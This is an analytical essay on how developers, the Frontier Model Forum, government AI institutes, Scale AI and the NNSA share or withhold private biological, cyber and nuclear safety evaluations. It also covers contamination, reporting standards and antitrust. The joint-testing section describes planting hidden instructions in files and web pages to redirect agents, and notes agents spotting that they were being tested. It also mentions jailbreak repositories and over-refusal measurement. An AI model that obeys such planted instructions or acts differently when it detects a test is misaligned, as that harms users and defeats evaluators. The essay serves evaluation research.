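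The test can still distinguish the newest models from those of 2025, but the latest ones are close together. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's system card, which is almost the same as SecureBio's figure for Astra. If the 322 questions are a sample of the problems that come up in virology, a score of 55% has a standard error of

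√(0.55 × 0.45 / 322) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 points. Models answer the same questions, so the error in a comparison between two of them is probably smaller than two independent samples would give. It is still hard to read much into a difference of three or four points, especially when testers treat refusals differently. If Astra refused 7.3% of the questions in SecureBio's run too, it got only about 53.6% of the whole test right, which is no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

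Models could in theory gain more than 40 points, but nobody knows how high a perfect virologist would score. SecureBio noticed in 2025 that models consistently disagreed with some of the experts' answers. The models could be wrong, but the errors in FrontierMath show that the answer key could be too.

Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the VCT but lower on World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%). SecureBio keeps World Class Bio and several other newer tests private. Astra scored 57.7% on a second version of the VCT. If that version consists mostly of new questions of similar difficulty, Astra's near-identical scores on the two versions are evidence that leaked questions haven't inflated its score on the original.

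Other biology tests show a similar pattern. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method used by exam boards that MLCommons is adopting, to identify which tasks still distinguish between models. They found that many no longer do but a harder group does, and that recent models have improved most on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. This gives lenders a reason to keep adding hard questions, even though these may also be the more hazardous ones.

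### Publishing a safer test instead

The Center for AI Safety and its partners took the opposite approach to hazardous questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), from 2024. They removed the hazardous content and published the rest as multiple-choice questions. These measure knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so the benchmark is called a proxy.

Anyone can run WMDP without asking permission, including a student with an open-weight model. Critics can read the questions and report mistakes. The owner doesn't have to vet anyone, and a developer doesn't have to send a model to an outsider or trust an intermediary. These are large advantages for research on removing hazardous knowledge from models, where many groups need to compare methods.

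WMDP can't directly test the knowledge that its creators removed. A model that knows the surrounding science but not the dangerous step could look more dangerous than it is, while one that has forgotten the published topics but kept the dangerous step could look safer than it is. The second error matters more, and a developer could accidentally cause it by tuning a forgetting method until the model's WMDP score fell. Publishing WMDP also risks contamination.

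The VCT's questions are closer to the work a virologist would need help with, and web search alone isn't enough to answer them. But fewer people can check the questions, and SecureBio has to decide whom to trust with them. Each new borrower also makes a leak more likely and harder to trace. Both tests leave out the most hazardous material, so neither can rule out that a model has more dangerous knowledge than its questions cover.

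A developer can use both WMDP and the VCT, as xAI does for Grok 4.6. A model that does badly on WMDP but well on the VCT has probably lost some textbook knowledge but kept its practical skill, so the low WMDP score should not reassure the developer.

### Checking a score without seeing the questions

Outsiders who can't read the questions can still ask how a developer used them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Two of its members work at SecureBio, so the nonprofit helped write the standard that readers may use to judge reports on its own test.

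The standard is a checklist under six headings:

- **The threat:** what danger the test relates to, which results would confirm or rule out a worrying ability, and an example question with a response.
- **The test:** the number and type of questions, how experts wrote the marking rules, and who or what graded the responses.
- **The model:** the exact version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out its best performance.
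- **The scores:** averages or maximums, the number of runs, the margin of error, and results under other conditions.
- **The comparison:** who the human experts were, how testers recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's.
- **The conclusion:** what the developer infers about risk, what would prove it wrong, and whether anyone disagreed.

Most of this information is safe to publish even when the questions are not. OpenAI's account of the VCT gives the number of questions, the marking rule, the experts' scores and the effect of refusals, so a reader can work out that Astra refused about 7% of the test. An example question is the hardest item to provide for a hazardous test, but SecureBio has already published one, and every developer that borrows the test could reprint it.

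When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave it out of the public report, show it to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. This is stricter than just withholding the detail, and more open than the Frontier Model Forum's disclosure tiers, some of which limit information to a small group. For classified material, the third party would also need clearance.

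The statement's value depends on what the third party checked. A third party that had only read OpenAI's full report could confirm that the public version was accurate. To confirm the score, it would need the questions, the answer key and the same version of the model, and would have to rerun the test or at least mark a sample of the responses. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a test that relies on private models or questions.

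OpenAI and SecureBio's separate runs on Astra already provide part of this check. Their scores differ by no more than about three points when both exclude refusals, so OpenAI probably didn't make a large mistake in running or marking the test. But both used SecureBio's questions and answer key, so an error in the key would affect both scores.

STREAM alone won't catch such an error, because it covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could complete every item on the checklist for a test with a bad answer key. A review of the questions themselves, like Epoch's review of FrontierMath, could find the error, and SecureBio could start with the answers on which models and experts disagree.

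## The Frontier Model Forum: sharing among competing developers

SecureBio lends its virology questions to competing developers one at a time. The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place for developers to lend private tests to each other. Its members already exchange jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and other sensitive information under a confidential agreement. The Forum has also mentioned "evaluation datasets", but there is no public record of one member giving another a full private set.

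### Members, money and control

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six were still the only members in June 2026, when the Forum's executive director testified before a committee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as an industry-supported nonprofit that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations, and has a policy against lobbying.

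Members fund the Forum through fees and oversee it through a board of their representatives. At launch, the founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the members' board.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and to publicly acknowledge their risks, among other criteria. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer can trail the current leaders and still qualify. xAI, which runs the virology test on its Grok models, may well meet that standard but isn't a member. A university laboratory or a small testing company can't qualify.

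### The March 2025 agreement

All the members signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025, 20 months after the Forum's launch. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about who is behind an attack.
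- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

A model's score on a dangerous-capability test would fit the last category. The test questions might fit too, but the Forum doesn't list them as an example.

The Frontier Model Forum describes the sharing as voluntary and restricts how recipients may use the information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. One is to inform evaluations, including automated benchmarks. Another is to develop safer models, for example by generating synthetic data and tuning a model on it to close a known gap.

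Testing and tuning both make sense for a jailbreak, because the recipient should test its model and then fix it. For a refusal test, permission to tune would be a problem, because a member could train its model on variants of the test's requests. A member that lends a test needs a rule that allows testing and forbids training. The full agreement may contain one, but it isn't public. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment on sharing safety research, also complains that outsiders can't tell how the agreement works or whether anyone enforces it.

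In February 2026, the Forum reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A jailbreak repository is the closest of these to an evaluation set, since a developer could try every jailbreak in it on its own model. But without agreed grading rules and settings, two developers' results wouldn't be comparable. The Forum gives no figures for how much members shared and doesn't say who supplied the information. It later wrote that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but didn't describe any.

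There is better public evidence that developers share information about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains an imitation of a rival's model on that model's outputs, in breach of the rival's terms. OpenAI has confirmed that it shares this information through the Forum. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that Anthropic and Google do too, although both declined to comment.

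### Why sharing raises antitrust questions

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and exchanging information can be part of such an agreement. If two companies tell each other next year's prices, each can raise its own with less fear that the other will undercut it. Launch dates and the abilities of unreleased models are similarly sensitive for AI companies.

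Safety evaluation results can reveal commercially sensitive information. If a developer tells five competitors that its unreleased model scored 62% on a biology test and can't launch until new filters are ready, they learn roughly how capable the model is and that it is nearly finished, and can change their own plans. The test questions reveal much less about the developer's business, so sharing them should raise fewer antitrust problems than sharing scores before a release. A joint promise not to release any model that scores above 60% would carry more antitrust risk than either, even if it made the public safer, because it would limit what the companies sell.

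Excluding other companies from a shared test could also cause trouble. If government buyers began to require a score on a test that only six companies could use, a seventh might complain that its competitors had shut it out of the market.

The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance. It hasn't published the details, but the narrow categories and the restrictions on use should help with both. The categories leave little reason to share commercial plans, and the restrictions bar recipients from using a competitor's information to build a better product.

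Meserole told the House committee that companies need clear guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export control law. He added that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, which makes sense because companies' safety and commercial motives for preventing it are hard to separate. They argue that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, but they also worry that cheaper imitations will take their customers. A company accused of distillation could portray the largest developers' cooperation as an attempt to protect their profits.

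The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that test prompts and technical content may fall under US arms and export regulations, which limit who can see them in different countries. A member company with researchers in London and Singapore might have to withhold another member's test from some of its own staff.

In September 2026, technology companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord at the White House. In *AI #188*, thezvi interprets it as permission for the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. The accord may make a federal antitrust case less likely, but it doesn't change the law, and states and private companies can also bring cases.

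### Three tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three tiers for information about biological safety tests: what a developer should publish, what it should show only to trusted experts and what it should keep private. The table applies these tiers to the biosecurity group's 500 questions on dangerous bacteria.

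| Part of the evaluation | Tier | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, number of questions and outline of the method | 1, public | Anyone |
| One sample question, with hazardous details such as the organism's name removed | 1, public | Anyone |
| Overall score, experts' score and general level of risk | 1, public | Anyone, unless the result exposes a weakness |
| Detailed method, full account of the threat, and techniques for drawing out the model's best performance | 2, trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators |
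| All 500 questions and the answer key | 3, private | Developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision |
| A specific way to make the model give hazardous answers | 3, private | Those who can act on it, until the developer fixes the problem or a set time passes |

The Forum is inconsistent about sharing the full set of questions. It puts private datasets in the most restricted tier, where the risks of sharing even with trusted networks outweigh the benefits. But in a footnote it suggests that evaluators, including those who work for developers, might share their own datasets through trusted networks such as the Forum, and it gives no conditions for doing so. The footnote is evidence that the Forum had considered the idea by March 2025, but not that any member had tried it.

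The tier for a result can also depend on what the result is. If a model appears unable to help with a biological attack, some experts want the developer to disclose more, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may keep most of the harmful detail private and publish only the overall risk level. This is a sensible way to avoid helping attackers, but it gives the public the least evidence about the most dangerous models. The public also has to trust the developer to decide which details are too hazardous to publish.

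Under the tiers, most details of how testers draw out a model's best performance stay within trusted networks, unlike under the STREAM reporting standard. The difference matters because a weak method can make a dangerous model look safe. The Forum acknowledges that many experts favour publishing these methods, but says there wasn't enough agreement.

### What is known about shared evaluation sets

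The Forum made its clearest statement about evaluation sets in its February 2026 update. It reported that it had used the agreement to develop resources for handling dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. These resources included "emerging practice documents for model outputs and related evaluation datasets".

That phrase could mean that the Forum had produced both documents and datasets, or only documents about outputs and datasets. Any datasets could also have been written for the purpose rather than taken from a member's existing private set. The Forum promised to share more about the resources later in the year. It also planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

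In May, the Forum was still working on both plans. It hoped to include other frontier companies and to use its systems to "develop, host and distribute" more safety tools, but named no new participant or evaluation set. In July, it wrote that developers increasingly keep tests of dangerous biological and cyber capabilities private. It also predicted a growing need for shared, access-controlled infrastructure for such tests in many languages, and suggested that government AI institutes could host sensitive ones securely. This prediction suggests that members did not yet have a common system for multilingual tests, though they could have had one for tests in English.

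As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no evaluation set, no practice document on dual-use prompts and no pilot with non-members. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scale the Forum proposed in November for rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. A common scale could help members decide which jailbreaks to tell each other about first. Neither the scale nor the nuclear classifier that Anthropic offered to members, which filters dangerous requests, is a set of test questions.

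The Forum may already have given its members datasets without announcing it, since it plans to share some materials that are too hazardous to publish. But outsiders can't rely on a sharing scheme when they don't know whether it exists.

The Forum's funding of tests is much better documented. Through the AI Safety Fund, it supported the Virology Capabilities Test and about 1,000 prompts from the company Nemesys Insights on bacterial threats. In June 2025, the bacterial prompts were awaiting review for information hazards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The virology test was already available, but borrowers get it from SecureBio, not through the members' agreement.

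SecureBio has since made a test, described in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, that partly overlaps with the Forum's dual-use work. Its prompts fall into three groups: those a model should refuse for everyone, 149 it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 it should always answer. The last group helps identify models that look safe because they refuse too much. SecureBio ran the test on 52 models from 10 developers. There is no evidence that these prompts are the datasets the Forum mentioned, but they show that an outside group can build such a test and use it to compare companies.

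### The case for an industry body

The Forum has a mixed record on speed. It took 20 months after its launch to reach a signed agreement and almost another year to report that the sharing was working. An industry body should still be able to act faster than a government, because its members don't need a new law. The Forum also has the legal groundwork in place now, so adding an evaluation set should take less time than starting from nothing.

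The members also have rare expertise in testing dangerous capabilities. If one member finds that a question's listed answer is wrong, it could tell the other five. Shared access doesn't guarantee such checking, since OpenAI's access to FrontierMath did little to correct that benchmark's many errors before 2026. But six expert teams would have a better chance of catching errors than one.

Confidentiality is the Frontier Model Forum's strongest argument. A company's lawyers may approve sharing a weakness with five competitors under contract when they would never approve publishing it. The Forum also wants sharing kept separate from mandatory incident reporting, because companies would share less if doing so triggered a duty to report to a regulator. This is plausible, but keeping them separate could leave six companies knowing about a serious weakness that the government doesn't know about.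 The Forum supports voluntary briefings for officials, which would help only if companies chose to give them.

Questions also get harder to keep confidential as more companies hold them. If each of the six companies had a 3% chance each year of accidentally letting a test into its training data, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. The Forum could reduce this risk by holding the set and running the test itself, but the companies that make up its board would then be overseeing tests of their own models.

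### Who checks the members, and who is left out

No outside body is known to check what members do with shared information. If they exchanged a biology test but kept the scores private, the public would not benefit from the comparable results. In its tiers, the Forum recommends publishing overall scores, but members' reports still differ. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Each report included useful details that the others omitted, and all three had gaps.

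Smaller developers could benefit most from a shared test because they can least afford to write their own. A company that releases an open-weight model can't recall it after finding that it gives dangerous advice on bacteria. Yet the agreement covers only the six members, and even the planned pilot would start with other frontier companies. The usual defence of such limits, that hazardous material should go to as few people as possible, is a good reason to vet borrowers, as SecureBio does, but not to require them to belong to an industry association.

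The tiers allow developers to show detailed methods to trusted researchers, but don't specify how a researcher becomes trusted. Mueller and Donoughe report that Forum grants have supported SecureBio's research on AI agents and its operational security. An independent evaluator can therefore receive funding from the Forum and supply tests to its members without seeing what the members share with each other.

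In July 2026, 37 organisations formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open security tools, as Raj reports in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*. Microsoft is the only one that also belongs to the Forum. Open sharing works well for tools that defenders everywhere need, but it would ruin a private evaluation set.

Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would follow the model of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors, though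 its enforcement powers are still unclear. Certified auditors might be suitable borrowers for private tests, so fewer independent evaluators would be excluded. But companies would still set the rules for their own inspectors, and the plan comes as Bill Gates and others criticize self-regulation.

The Forum has already accepted an outside check on one sensitive project. With the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, it funded a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out biological procedures. Independent experts in biosafety and national security review the results, and their review determines whether and when the results are published. A similar panel could inspect a shared evaluation set and compare the members' scores without making any questions public. To answer the objection about oversight, the panel would need the right to publish its own conclusions, including ones the members disliked.

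## Government institutes: test material shared across borders and from classified sources

Government testing institutes don't sell AI models, so they avoid the Frontier Model Forum's problem of companies overseeing tests of their own products. Some can also draw on classified knowledge. But governments have reasons to withhold test material. A leak could help an enemy, and companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares their secrets with other countries.

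Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that the network has since refocused on the science of testing and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI coordinates the network in 2026.

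### Testing agents in nine languages

The network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, then a third, larger one on AI agents. In the third, Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The European Commission announced the EU's part in July 2025 in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, and the full report followed in January 2026.

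*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's strand, in which each agent attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else. In a third group, a careless agent could cause harm, for example by posting a list of tweets without noticing that one contained a password. The tools only simulated their effects, so no agent could really send money or post a tweet.

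Seven public benchmarks supplied 148 of the 158 tasks: AgentHarm (32), Agent Safety Bench (31), InjecAgent (25), ToolEmu (25), BrowserART (18), AgentDojo (13) and HarmBench (4). Kenya wrote the other 10, on frauds such as phishing and impersonation. The institutes rewrote some of the public tasks because a question written for a chatbot ("how can I do this?") must become an instruction ("do this for me") to test an agent.

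Two models served as agents, one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights, and two others judged the results. Seah and colleagues don't name any of the four. Human annotators also labelled the runs, and the scores are based on their labels. On average across languages, the closed model passed 46% of the tasks and the open one 23%. These scores reflect more than safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to complete it.

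The institutes were more interested in possible problems with the test itself. The two judge models' ratings differed from the human annotators' on about 23% and 28% of runs, and were usually more lenient. In one case, the judge models classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Some agents identified the test as a simulation. One completed a fake application for a US social security number, then added that such simulations should be used responsibly.

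Language made the scores harder to interpret. On the leakage tasks, the open model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team, which handled Farsi, suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in that language and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and Intercode, public collections of 40 and 79 hacking puzzles. They made ten attempts at each puzzle and changed one setting at a time:

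- Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra solutions.
- The uncertainty in the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts per puzzle.
- More random output (a higher temperature) hurt one model but not the other. The detailed analysis identifies the affected one as Model E, while the list of lessons in the same report calls it Model F.

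The puzzles were sometimes faulty. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One Intercode prompt named the file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Because the puzzle is public, the institutes could print the faulty prompt in their report, and other Intercode users can now correct it.

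### Why public tasks say little about private ones

The exercise's use of public benchmarks is poor evidence that the institutes won't share their private tests. The exercise was meant to compare methods, which doesn't require secret questions, and public tasks let the institutes publish their examples and mistakes. Seah and colleagues list the shortage of public agent tests as a limitation and suggest writing new tests for future exercises.

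But the exercise doesn't show that the institutes are willing to share private tests, either. Kenya's tasks were new, but they covered ordinary fraud. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter summary, also credits France with new tasks, but the full report lists France's contribution as extracts from AgentDojo. The report doesn't name the US as a participant. The cybersecurity strand used the US institute's version of Cybench, but that version was already on a public website, so sharing it required no trust.

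At least two members have been willing to experiment. Singapore has let its private prompts run on Google's Gemini, and the UK institute took part in a 2024 trial of secure enclaves. When the members met in San Diego in 2025, they agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation. They left open what information to share, because a detailed method can also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

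A private set would also have forced the institutes to divide the work differently. Singapore ran the main tests on its own software, Moonshot, but six other members translated the tasks and annotated the results, so their staff could read everything in the set. Most countries started with a machine translation. Canada's team used Microsoft's Bing Translator, which would have sent a private set to a company that develops AI models. The closed agent and the closed judge model would also have exposed the tasks to their developers if they ran on their developers' servers. The judge would have received both the task and a record of everything the agent did.

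An institute could avoid these leaks by using human translators and running open models on its own machines. France ran one variation of the test on a model it hosted itself. But this approach would be slower, and the models a government most wants to test are usually closed.

### What institutes gain and risk by sharing

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers sharing from the position of the two institutes that had the most to share, because their countries had leading AI companies. If institutes agree on how to test, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to a country with weaker standards. Sharing also makes smaller institutes more capable, so they can contribute their own research, and it builds trust that could be useful in a crisis.

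The main risks are leaks and the loss of companies' cooperation. An institute that can't compel a company to provide information depends on the company's goodwill, and without that goodwill it may not know what to ask for. Thurnherr also warns of a research "monoculture". If every institute uses the same method, they all miss the same things, and a shared strategy is harder to correct later.

To decide what to share, Thurnherr sorts material into three categories based on whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

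| Category | Examples | What the institute should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Testing software, evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the whole network |
| "Gray area" | Detailed test methods, including the tasks and ways of drawing out dangerous abilities; results for released models | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, companies' proprietary data | Withhold from the network, but perhaps share with a single ally |

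The network's third exercise mostly used material from the first category, such as shared software and public tasks. A private evaluation set is harder to categorize. Thurnherr puts tasks in the gray area, but questions that would clearly help someone make a weapon fail the second test and belong with the high-trust material. If so, two allied institutes whose staff hold security clearances are more likely to exchange them than a network of ten institutes is.

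Thurnherr's ratings are one researcher's judgments about broad categories, as the paper acknowledges, and don't describe what the institutes do. The paper also assumes that companies will punish an institute for sharing too much, which is a good reason to protect a company's unreleased results but a much weaker reason to protect questions the institute wrote itself.

### Scale AI as a tester for the US government

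A government can also let a company run its tests. Scale AI, which created BrowserART, is best known for labelling data that developers use to train models. In February 2025, the company became the first outside evaluator that the US AI Safety Institute authorised to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported.

The institute and Scale AI's research lab were to develop the tests together, and Scale would run them. Developers of any size could volunteer a model, have it tested once, and choose whether to share the results with the US institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale named mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. It argued that governments would otherwise need to build their own testing facilities, which would be expensive and still might not meet the demand.

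Scale didn't say in its announcement who would hold the questions or whether developers could read them. Its terms for sharing results were clearer and favoured developers. A company could keep a bad result from the government, which makes the shared results look better than the full set. If Scale allowed repeat tests, a company could also submit several versions of a model and share only the best score, as developers did on Chatbot Arena. Scale also advertised the tests as a way to improve a model's performance before release, which encourages developers to tune their models to the test.

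Scale also sold training data, so it had to keep that data separate from the private tests it held. If the same staff worked on both, a test question or a close variant could end up in data that a developer bought in good faith, and both companies might miss it.

In June 2025, Meta paid around $15 billion for 49% of Scale, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The shares carry no votes. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta's effort to build more powerful AI. The deal raised concerns that Meta could learn about its rivals' work. OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to cut ties too, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

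Jason Droege, who took over from Wang, insisted that Meta was a customer like any other. "There's no preferential access that they have to anything," he said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Meta's shares carry no votes, which partly supports his claim, because Meta can't use them to order Scale to hand over a rival's results.

But an intermediary needs its users' trust, which it can lose without breaking any rules. Before submitting an unreleased model, a rival of Meta would have to believe that Scale's staff would never mention its results to former colleagues now at Meta. Outsiders would have to believe that Scale graded Meta's models as strictly as everyone else's, even though Meta owned nearly half the company. These are reasons for distrust, but they aren't evidence that Scale leaked or altered anything. South Korea's institute evidently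 didn't consider them disqualifying, since Scale AI (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding with it that October.

It's unclear whether any developer took a test under the US arrangement. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since expanded its direct work with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let it evaluate models before and after release. Scale could still have a role, but CAISI no longer needs an intermediary to reach the developers that have signed these agreements.

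Scale AI has also proposed a framework for national security testing in which the government commissions outside evaluators to design and run tests and report the findings back to it. This would stop developers from hiding bad results, but it does not address who owns the evaluator.

Meta's investment came four months after Scale's appointment, so a government that checks an intermediary's ownership only at the start may soon be relying on a company whose ownership has changed. A contract could require the intermediary to report any large investment and return the test material if the government objects. That would protect the files, but employees who had read the questions could still remember them when they changed jobs.

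### Turning nuclear secrets into a classifier

A private company can't easily test whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Anthropic therefore let the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, red-team its models, meaning that experts would try to make them misbehave. The pilot began with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

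The model went to the people with the secrets, so the NNSA could ask whatever it liked without showing its questions to Anthropic's ordinary staff. But a developer needs more than a verdict if it wants to stop misuse. After a year of red teaming, the two organisations started to work on a classifier, a model that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic describes the process in these steps:

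1. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon and not about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it show the list to Anthropic's team.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Using example prompts from the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
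4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

Because the prompts were artificial, the NNSA didn't have to reveal classified details, and Anthropic didn't have to show the government its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

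In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. All the errors were therefore missed prompts, which made up 3.8% of the total and 5.2% of the concerning prompts. This means about 73% of the prompts were concerning (0.038 / 0.052). If there were 300 in total, roughly 220 were concerning, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 80 were harmless.

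Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms will be rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of getting all 80 right (0.99⁸⁰). In real use, nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless. If that classifier screened 100,000 harmless conversations and 20 dangerous ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch 19 of the dangerous ones.

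When Anthropic tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East. Anthropic identified these as harmless only after a second system reviewed groups of flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This shows it worked outside the original test, but red teamers may be easier to catch than someone trying to hide a weapons project.

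The detection rate may also be too high. Anthropic adjusted the classifier between rounds of testing, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company used the artificial prompts for both training and testing. If it used any of the same prompts for both, the rate partly measures how well the classifier memorized its training data.

Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build similar safeguards in partnership with the NNSA. A developer that used the approach would save a lot of work but would still need the NNSA to check its classifier, because only the NNSA knows the secrets that determine whether a label is right.

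### What the classifier can't tell another developer

The classifier examines what people discuss with a model, but not what the model could tell them, which the NNSA's red teaming examined. Suppose one company's model can provide the solution to a difficult problem in weapon design and another's can't. The classifier would flag a user who asked either model for it. A developer that receives the classifier therefore still doesn't know whether its own model is dangerous, or how it compares with Claude.

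This matters most for open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can put a classifier in front of it, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without one. A company that plans to publish weights therefore needs to find out beforehand what knowledge the model contains, and it can only do that by testing the model.

The recipient also can't judge what the indicators leave out. If the NNSA considered a warning sign too sensitive to include, the classifier may miss conversations that contain it, and the artificial prompts won't reveal the gap because they come from the same source. The 94.8% figure measures how well the classifier applies the NNSA's unclassified guidance, but only people with clearance can judge how much of the real danger that guidance covers. They will also have to update the list if models begin to help with steps that nobody worried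 about in 2024.

If many companies used the same classifier, they would also share its mistakes, which isn't entirely bad. If five separate classifiers each independently missed 5.2% of dangerous requests, a given dangerous request would have about a 23% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.948⁵), compared with 5.2% for a single shared classifier. But a request that got past the shared classifier would work at all five companies, and anyone who obtained a copy could privately try different wordings until one passed. MLCommons keeps its AILuminate grader secret for a similar reason.

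Anthropic could lend other developers its artificial prompts, which it called a "robust evaluation set", without exposing classified material. This would be a middle course between lending the classifier and lending the test. Each company could measure its own filters against the same prompts and report comparable figures. The prompts still wouldn't measure a model's knowledge, since the NNSA checked how the classifier labelled them, not how well a model answered them.

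### Sharing only the verdict

The US government has chosen to keep its cyberattack test secret and share some of the results. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers take part voluntarily and can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

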